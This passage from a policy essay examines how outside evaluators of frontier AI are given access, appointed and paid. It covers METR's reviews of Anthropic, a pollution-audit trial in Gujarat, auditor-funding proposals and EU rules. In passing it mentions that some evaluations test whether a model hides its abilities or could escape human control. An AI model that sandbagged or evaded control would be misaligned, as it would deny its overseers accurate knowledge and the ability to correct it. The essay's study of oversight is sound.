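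| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Leave without being named before approving the use of their information | Where redacted information mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic used neither power; METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Assessment and review of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Redact non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted material, and whether findings depended on it |

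A company should be able to correct its report after a good review, but readers could then think the report had been sound from the start. METR dealt with this by publishing a review of the report as it first received it, alongside an updated one. In May, it advised readers to use the original.

A veto is the strongest of these powers. Like the silent exit in METR's pilot, it can make the published results look too favourable. Even an unused veto can influence evaluators, because they know a harsh review might never appear. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They had started it before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators on 15 October, so the old terms still applied when it came out five days later.

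A company's right to redact does less harm if the evaluator can say when the company has used it. Suppose an evaluator bases a conclusion on ten pieces of evidence and the company removes six. If the evaluator can't mention this, readers will think the conclusion rests on the other four, and may decide that the evaluator reasoned badly. Disclosing the redactions lets readers know that they are missing something important. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

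METR may disclose that redactions were made, but this doesn't show whether they were justified. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold the non-public evidence it had shared with METR. In November, METR quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Someone else with access to the full text could decide whether each redaction met agreed criteria, which would be much less work than repeating the assessment.

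Companies may want to redact more when evaluators have greater access. In the pilot with four companies, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so. The November assessment examined one company in much more depth, and its public version left out most of the best evidence. The two projects also covered different subjects, so greater access may not be the only reason for the difference.

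### Two scales for access and assurance

Two papers from January 2026 propose scales that would make it easier to describe what an outsider could check.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues look separately at access to the model, information about it, and the time available. They define three access levels. At level 1, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. At level 2, they can see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information. At level 3, they have full access to the model's inner workings, including its weights, and comprehensive information.

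In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit justifies. At each higher level, the auditors see more and have to take less on trust. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the best current practice. The highest level uses continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

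Neither paper organises its levels around the four requirements of an honest result, but the levels roughly correspond to them as follows.

| Level | Is the number what the run produced? | Were other runs left out? | Did the model train on the questions? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access 1 | Can only rerun the test | Cannot tell | Indirect signs | Can check the published reasoning |
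| Access 2 | Yes, if the information includes logs | Only from what the company supplies | Better probes, but no proof of absence | Yes, with more context |
| Access 3 | Yes, with full logs | Yes, if the list of runs is complete | Yes, if the information includes the training data | Yes |
| Assurance 1 | Yes, if the logs are genuine | Mostly on the company's word | Mostly on the company's word | Yes |
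| Assurance 2 | Yes, with some cross-checks | Can compare the list with other records | Can examine the company's search of its data | Yes |
| Assurance 3 | Yes, with little reliance on the company | Would probably find missing runs | Can search independently | Yes |
| Assurance 4 | Yes, even against forgery | Yes, even against concealment | Yes, apart from leaks that no search can recognise | Yes |

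Access to a model's weights doesn't help much with the second requirement, because the weights contain no record of which tests the company ran. An auditor needs to compare the company's list of runs with records kept for another purpose. Suppose one run of a 500-question benchmark uses 20,000 tokens per question, or 10 million in total. If the company lists one run but its usage records show 80 million tokens spent on that benchmark, the auditor should ask about the other 70 million. The company may have used them for debugging or for seven unreported runs, and the logs should show which.

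METR's November assessment shows why it is useful to rate the three kinds of access separately rather than combine them into a single level. METR had no access to the unreleased models, so it would score lower on model access than an ordinary customer, who can at least query a released one. But it had far more information than any customer, and eleven weeks to study it. On the assurance scale, the assessment couldn't reach level 3 or 4, because METR relied largely on Anthropic's records and Anthropic could refuse requests. Brundage and colleagues don't think anyone can yet carry out audits at those levels.

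### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who must request every document sees only what the company chooses to hand over, and has to know what to ask for. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its internal systems, and can find things nobody thought to mention. This access is particularly useful for finding unreported runs.

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote its open letter of September 2026 for this kind of work. Under its terms, evaluators have the final say over their reports, apart from limited redactions.

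On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that they have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

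OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessors of its own, including Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman notes.

Having no veto brings Anthropic closer to the letter's terms, but it's less clear whether its redactions are "limited". In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers almost everything an evaluator learns from working inside the company. Anthropic said it redacted only information that could help other developers move faster, but the terms METR disclosed didn't limit it to that purpose. A contract could list the permitted reasons for redacting information and require the company to cite one for each redaction.

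Access also doesn't produce evidence by itself. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face (itself a possible evaluator of Anthropic), says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. An evaluator working inside the company could spend weeks reading documents and form an opinion that nobody else can test.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a more detailed version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote it in a personal capacity, six weeks before the November assessment came out. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists have to trust their honesty but not their judgement on difficult questions. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside researchers could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell which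 evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

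Cotra also doubts that auditing is the right goal for now. Companies' claims about whether humans could lose control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, so she wants investigators to produce new evidence instead of checking the claims. This is a good objection to auditing general statements about safety, but it applies much less to "60% on B", or to "not yet by a factor of 2", which METR compared with a number. Auditors could start with precise claims like these while researchers work out how to test the vaguer ones.

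### How long the evidence needs to stay secret

Anthropic gives two main reasons for confidentiality in its October post. Some information could help people misuse its models, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said it made the November redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling models safely, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to go faster.

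Preventing a faster race is a serious reason for redaction, especially if METR is right about the pace. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same secrecy protects its lead over competitors. Giving each redaction an end date could address the risk without making the secrecy permanent. On that date, the company would have to publish the material or persuade an independent reviewer that it was still sensitive.

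| Redacted material | Reason to withhold it | When it could become public |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of an unreleased model | Reveals the company's progress | When the company releases the model, or after a fixed period if it never does |
| Computing power and headcount | Reveals its plans and costs | After perhaps a year |
| An effective training method | Could speed up other developers | Once competitors have it or it is out of date |
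| A weakness in a model's safeguards | Could help attackers | Once the company has fixed it and withdrawn the affected models |
| Instructions for making a weapon | Could help someone cause mass harm | Possibly never |

Faster progress should make many of these secrets go out of date sooner. A training detail that used to be obsolete after a year should be obsolete after about six months if all the leading companies now progress twice as fast. But a company that is a year behind Anthropic could still learn from a six-month-old detail. If Anthropic wants to avoid helping such companies catch up, the time limit on secrecy would have to be longer than their lag, at least for training methods. That reasoning wouldn't justify withholding an old headcount figure or the scores of a model that customers can already test.

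A company could use even a short delay in publication to get past an important date, such as a share sale or a vote on new rules. The independent reviewer should set the publication date when the evaluator finishes the report, and the company shouldn't be able to postpone it alone. METR could also publish a hash of the full text straight away, so that readers can later check whether the text has changed.

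Delayed publication would let other researchers check METR's judgement, and evaluators would know that they might have to defend their reasoning in public. It would help less with decisions that people have to make now. At twice the old pace of progress, a year's delay covers what used to take two years, and Anthropic might have replaced the models in the report by the time anyone outside could read the evidence. Officials deciding whether a current model needs restrictions would need to see the unredacted report immediately, under their own confidentiality rules.

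## Who should appoint, pay and check the auditors

An auditor with full access to a company's records can still write a lenient report if the company chose the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a trial with factories in India.

### How polluters bought clean reports

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

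*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 on average for a pollution audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported, and hardly anyone trusted the results.

The researchers worked with the regulator to try out a different system in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants around two cities, and about half of them stayed under the old rules. For the other half, four things changed:

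- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

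Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took new measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. About 56% of these readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that about 85% were, which means they had falsely reported about 29% of the readings as compliant. The auditors also tended to report figures just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

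The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the drop didn't happen because more honest firms took over the work.

The plants in the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that the four researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollution combined. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell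 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and an accurate report put them at the most risk. In over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power. It did so in less than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

### Why nobody knows which change mattered most

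Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

When the accuracy bonus began, auditors in the new system suddenly reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution, although their readings had been falling until then. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients. These changes hint that the bonus and the checks each improved reporting, but the researchers didn't randomise either one, so something else may explain the changes.

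The changes probably also depend on each other. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If it had only added surprise checks, auditors known to be lenient would still have won new clients. Random assignment alone would have failed if the fee hadn't covered the cost of the work. The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but weak evidence for a policy that copies only one part of it.

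Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. The plant pays a fixed price. J-PAL's summary doesn't specify whether the surprise checks and bonuses continued. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

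### What changed for financial auditors in 2002

Financial auditing still works much like Gujarat's old system. The company chooses and pays its audit firm and can fire it. *Accounting’s Big Lie*, by the American watchdog group POGO, criticizes this arrangement. In the best-known failure, Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from consulting for it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

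After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* (2019), the board registers audit firms, sets standards for them, inspects their work and disciplines them, and it can exempt a firm from the restrictions on other services case by case. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress only ordered a study of the idea.

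The act's effect is harder to measure than the effect in Gujarat was, because Congress didn't choose at random which audits the new rules would cover. Duflo and colleagues discussed the act in 2013, but knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. The act took away the consulting fees, but auditors still earned an audit fee that the company could end.

Better evidence that the main fee matters comes from credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Griffin and Tang found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by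 investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both are consistent with the Gujarat results.

### Five proposals for AI

All the main proposals for AI would have someone other than the developer check its work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The table compares five proposals with the Gujarat trial and gives the most likely arrangement where a proposal leaves a point open.

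| System | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove the auditor | Who loses if the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | A random draw | A central pool | The regulator | The auditor, through lower pay, and the public |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | AI companies, through the fund | The fund | The auditor, through lost work, and the public |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse, by ending accreditation | The auditor, through lost work, and the public |
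| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, or the government by ending the licence | The verifier, if it loses its licence, and the public |
| Insurers | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer up to the policy's limit, then the public |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The public |

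### A fund or clearinghouse between company and auditor

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. The fund would also move assessors to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. (Tlaie was then a fellow at SaferAI, which rates AI companies, so organisations like it could benefit.)

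This removes each company's financial leverage over its auditor, but the companies together would still have leverage over the fund. If four companies contributed equally, each could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. Koivula and Tlaie try to limit this by setting contributions with a formula and putting a nonprofit in charge. They also suggest starting the fund with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. A formula doesn't help much if companies can stop paying, so the fund would need long contracts or a law to keep them paying. The Gujarat trial didn't face this problem because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

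The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and help fund them. It would also assign auditors to developers, so it comes closest to what Gujarat tested. But paying its fees would be voluntary for the industry, so a company that expects a bad audit could stay out, just as companies could silently leave METR's pilot. The Federation would presumably answer that recent state and European laws are making evaluation central to AI governance, and that a company that needs an audit anyway has some reason to choose one that people will believe. I expect that reasoning to hold only if buyers and officials treat a missing audit as a bad sign.

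### Verifiers competing for developers' business

In the most popular type of American proposal, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers, who compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a version of it into model legislation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, follows this pattern. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, a licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework would be adequate if followed, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer follows it.

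AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, giving them a financial reason to be lenient. Gujarat's experience supports this. Its old auditors also needed a state certificate, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, yet they falsely passed 29% of the readings.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, answers that competing verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes" and could improve their methods faster than a law could.

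Outcomes are a good test of verifiers when failures are common, but a poor one for rare disasters. If a verifier's clients suffer ten data thefts a year and everyone else's suffer two, the government will soon notice. But suppose careful verification leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and lenient verification leaves 2%. After five years, a lenient verifier would still have a 90% chance of a clean record, against 95% for a careful one. Outcomes would reveal the difference only after the harm had happened. A law could keep the licences and the competition over methods, but assign each developer a verifier at random.

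### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money, so it has a reason to send in careful auditors. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned jointly by the leading AI companies. Each company would lose money from another's accident, so they would have reason to enforce standards and review each other's incidents. Dattani works for a company that insures AI and would probably gain from more demand for such cover.

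However, insurers can't price AI risks without information about their customers' systems. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers don't know which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that several insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI.

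The largest harms are also too large to insure. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours liability for AI companies, points out in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that no plausible policy could pay for a million deaths. Insurers therefore have less reason to check. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the policy covers $1 billion, and a $5 million audit would lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The audit would save society $100 million on average but save the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would rationally skip it.

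Supporters reply that insurers often have better incentives than their customers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours. Its owner has little reason to pay for that protection, but a company that insures the whole street gains from all of it. The argument works well for moderate harms spread over many customers. It also depends on the law, because if a developer owes nothing for the harm it causes, neither does its liability insurer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, therefore told California's advisers that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability.

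Insurers would also have little interest in most benchmark scores. If a company exaggerates its model's coding score, the usual result is a disappointed customer. An insurer would want to check the score only if customers could sue over it and the policy covered such claims.

### Government testers

Government testers, such as the British and American institutes, don't need a developer's fee, and a law can give them access that a private evaluator would have to negotiate. An article in Fortune (2026) compares AI with aircraft and medicine, where the manufacturer doesn't make the final decision on whether its product is safe enough.

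The main worry is political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. A government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals may not want to embarrass them. The Federation's clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure because it would be a federal body. The Federation replies that agencies can still usefully oversee private auditors. Politicians could then influence who gets accredited, but would find it harder to change the result of a particular audit.

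None of the five is a complete answer. The clearinghouse has the best method of appointing auditors, and insurance has the best way of making someone pay for mistakes, at least for moderate harms. In a combined system, a clearinghouse could assign auditors at random, all large developers could pay a compulsory fee, and auditors could carry insurance against their own negligence. Government testers would then be most useful for work that involves secret or dangerous information.

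### If auditors need auditors, where does it stop?

Each of these proposals requires people to trust another organisation. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, quoted in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, says that people will always doubt an auditor paid by its client, so accreditors have to "sit above that". Some of this oversight already exists. *AI Tester Accreditation*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, describes a scheme for accrediting companies that test AI, and the standards body ISO (2025) has published requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage AI.

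But someone has to check the accreditors. In American accounting, the oversight board checks the auditors, the securities regulator oversees the board, and Congress can change the powers of both. The top layer isn't necessarily the most secure. A budget bill known as H.R. 1 proposed moving the board's work elsewhere, and the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, objected.

Extra layers of oversight also tend to be further from the evidence. An accreditor can check that an audit firm has qualified staff and a conflict-of-interest policy, but it will rarely know whether the firm overlooked seven unreported test runs at one client.

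Checkers could also examine each other's work, so that nobody has to be at the top. There are four main ways to do this, each with a different weakness.

**Random rechecks.** Let g be an auditor's gain from one lenient report, q the chance that someone rechecks it, d the chance that the recheck exposes it, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Leniency doesn't pay on average if

q × d × L > g

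With Gujarat's 20% recheck rate and a 90% chance of exposure, L has to be more than about 5.6 times g. Random assignment also helps, because an auditor that the company can't rehire has less to gain from pleasing it.

The rechecker could also be dishonest, but it doesn't need to rank above the auditor. A clearinghouse could send the same logs to two firms without telling either who the other is, and bring in a third if they disagree. If each firm independently had a 20% chance of passing a misleading claim, both would pass it only 4% of the time. If both relied on the same forged logs, or both hoped for work from the same company, both could pass it up to 20% of the time. The checkers' independence from each other therefore matters more than their number.

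The clearinghouse could also test auditors by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the clearinghouse could arrange for a company to leave two known runs off the list it gives the auditor. A careful auditor would find them in the computing records. Because the clearinghouse already knows which runs are missing, it doesn't need a better auditor to judge the first one. It would have to correct the list afterwards, and the test would fail if the company warned the auditor.

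When an evaluator publishes the questions, answers and logs, any competent reader can check the grading. If the answer is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a computer can do most of the checking, so readers have to trust very few people. But public logs don't show whether the company made other runs, and METR had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Publishing evidence also helps only if someone checks it, and an error in FrontierMath's public sample went uncorrected for almost a year.

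A rival evaluator can build its reputation by finding mistakes that others missed. Even under Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, though the extra income evidently wasn't enough to keep reports honest across the market. Rival AI evaluators also need access to a company's records, and if the company decides who gets it, the strictest evaluator may never see them.

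An auditor that has to pay damages for negligent reports has a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking its work. Fathom reports that it is currently almost entirely unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or the business using a system would be liable if the system passed an evaluation and later caused harm. Open-ended liability could deter good evaluators. A narrower rule might make auditors liable for claiming to have done checks they did not do, but not for every harm a model causes. Lawsuits are slow, though, and a victim has to discover that a report was wrong before suing over it.

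These four methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Rechecks can include secret records, open evidence lets outsiders find mistakes that a small group of checkers all missed, rivals have a reason to look for them, and liability makes being caught expensive. So the chain of checkers doesn't have to end with an organisation that everyone trusts.

An authority does have to run the random draw, make the company open its records and punish false reports, as the regulator did in Gujarat. But outsiders can check much of that work without any expertise in AI. The authority could publish the list of auditors in advance and use a public lottery result to pick one, so that anyone could repeat the draw. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether the authority had ignored an unfavourable report, so the auditor should be free to publish its main findings without permission.

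### Where AI differs from pollution

The Gujarat colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same outlets about ten days after the auditor did. But an AI company may have updated its model by then, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Fathom draws the same contrast with financial auditors, who examine a fixed set of books.

This is a bigger problem for testing a model than for auditing a claim. If a company announces that its model scored 60% on B, a second auditor can mark the same 500 answers a year later, as long as the company has to keep the logs of that run and a copy of the model. The Gujarat system should therefore suit audits of past results better than open-ended judgements about what a model might do.

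Gujarat's auditors also had legal limits to measure against, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, whereas AI often has no agreed limit. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company tests AI systems, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what good performance is. A client that helps set the criteria could get a favourable result even from an auditor it didn't choose, so the clearinghouse would have to set them before assigning the auditor. An accuracy bonus would also require a right answer to compare the auditor's result with. There is one for the number of questions a model answered correctly, but not for the chance that a model will escape human control.

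Few people can do the harder kinds of evaluation. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to work under the new system than it had room for. If only four organisations can test whether a model hides its abilities, choosing among them at random does little to stop a company from building a relationship with all four. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which give the auditor more time to learn but also to become friendly with the company.

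Ordinary auditors could still do much of the record checking, such as counting runs. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, told Fathom that clients currently can't tell which evaluators are competent, and that accreditation is the first thing he would build. Accrediting auditors separately for record checks and technical tests would create enough record checkers to make choosing among them at random useful.

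There are also far fewer leading AI developers than plants in Gujarat, so researchers couldn't divide the companies into two large groups and compare them. They could randomise claims instead. Suppose the leading developers publish 40 important scores in a year, and 10 of them are misleading. A random recheck of eight scores would have a 92% chance of including at least one misleading score. Researchers could also let developers choose the auditor for half the claims and assign auditors at random for the other half. The same independent team could then recheck a sample from each half.

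With 40 claims a year, such a trial would need several years to detect anything but a large difference. It could still show whether random assignment makes AI auditors more accurate. Even with more accurate audits, companies might keep publishing misleading scores if being caught did them little harm. In Gujarat, plants outside the most polluting fifth or so rarely faced the harshest penalties, and most of them hardly changed their emissions.

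## What laws and governments require

How much a company stands to lose from a misleading score depends largely on the law. Europe and the United States now have several sets of rules on testing the most advanced AI models, but these mostly concern severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None requires anyone to check a claim like "60% on B" in an ordinary product announcement.

The table covers the rules that applied in December 2026 or already had a start date.

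| Rule and status | Claims that get an outside check | Who counts as independent | What the checker can see | What becomes public | After a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, but tied to a binding law) | Assessments of systemic risk | Qualified outsiders; a scoring system is still a proposal | The model's inner workings and a version with few safeguards | Summaries, in some cases | A fine, if the company misleads the Commission |
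| European Commission's own evaluations (in force) | Compliance with the AI Act, and systemic risk | Experts whose ties the Commission has weighed | Up to everything the company's employees can see | Little; most material is confidential | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | None | No definition | Whatever the company allows | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
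| New York's RAISE Act (starts January 2027) | None | No definition | Whatever the company allows | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary for companies) | Models' hacking ability | Government agencies do the testing | The model, up to 30 days early | Nothing so far | No published penalty |
| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | Whether safety controls work | No definition | No definition | No stated duty; reports go to a board committee | No new legal penalty |

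### When Europe requires an outside evaluator

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread widely. The Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, but its Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, does. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, must show compliance in another way.

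According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Both exceptions make sense, since a minor update doesn't need a full outside assessment and few organisations can do this work. But under the first, a company will probably rely on its own test results to show that a model is comparably safe. Low scores on dangerous abilities help its case, and if the exception applies, no outside evaluator is there to question them. Under the second, a company that offers a short deadline and a low fee may have trouble finding an evaluator, so much depends on what the Commission accepts as reasonable efforts.

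Evaluators who do get involved should have good access. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Readers get much less, since the overview says companies publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, and not for models that qualify as similarly safe. Companies also have to keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. If those records include test logs, an auditor could still re-mark the answers long after the company has replaced the model.

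### What the Commission can demand for itself

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to test models itself. The EU AI Act's *Article 92* allows this when a company's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

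The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the servers it runs on and every level of access that employees have. It can separately demand documents, which could include the logs and the list of runs. On paper, these powers are enough to check all four requirements of an honest result. An important gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. The Commission's powers might therefore not cover the unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

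The Commission can also order a company to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Private evaluators who want to keep their questions secret usually have to rely on the company's promise. The Commission may find it just as hard to tell whether a company obeyed, but it can punish one it catches disobeying.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach.

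These penalties apply to what a company tells the Commission, not to what it tells customers. But Annex XI of the Act requires makers of the most advanced models to include evaluation results in their technical documentation, which the Commission can request. If a company advertised 60% on B and its documentation showed eight runs with scores between 51% and 60%, officials could see the difference. They would have no duty to tell anyone, and the Act doesn't make the advertisement an offence.

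### Who counts as independent in Brussels

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any earlier evaluations they did for it. The company under evaluation can object to an expert but must give reasons.

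The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, criticized an earlier draft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) compared the draft with the rules of two EU agencies. The medicines agency bars experts who worked for the industry in the past three years, and the food safety agency asks experts to declare interests from the past five years. Uuk also pointed out that the draft didn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest, or the Commission to publish its findings.

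The final regulation requires a declaration and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. Past ties are still weighed and don't automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk had also asked for a 12-month ban on taking a job with an AI company after an evaluation, but the article on experts doesn't include one. The regulation does have a rule about later jobs for the outside lawyers and technical experts a company can send to read the confidential file when the Commission proposes a fine. If one of them goes to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they have to tell the Commission. This rule is meant to protect trade secrets, but a similar one for evaluators would be easy to write.

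Uuk's proposal would have let people move directly from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because there are so few qualified candidates, and then applied tighter limits on past ties. Medical guideline panels also let people with conflicts of interest contribute expertise, but they separate those people from other members by role, whereas Uuk would use time.

The European Commission's AI Office is working on a system for scoring the evaluators whom the companies hire under the Code. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations. The Office proposed to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their managerial, financial and operational independence from the company. It published a report in October but said its views might change.

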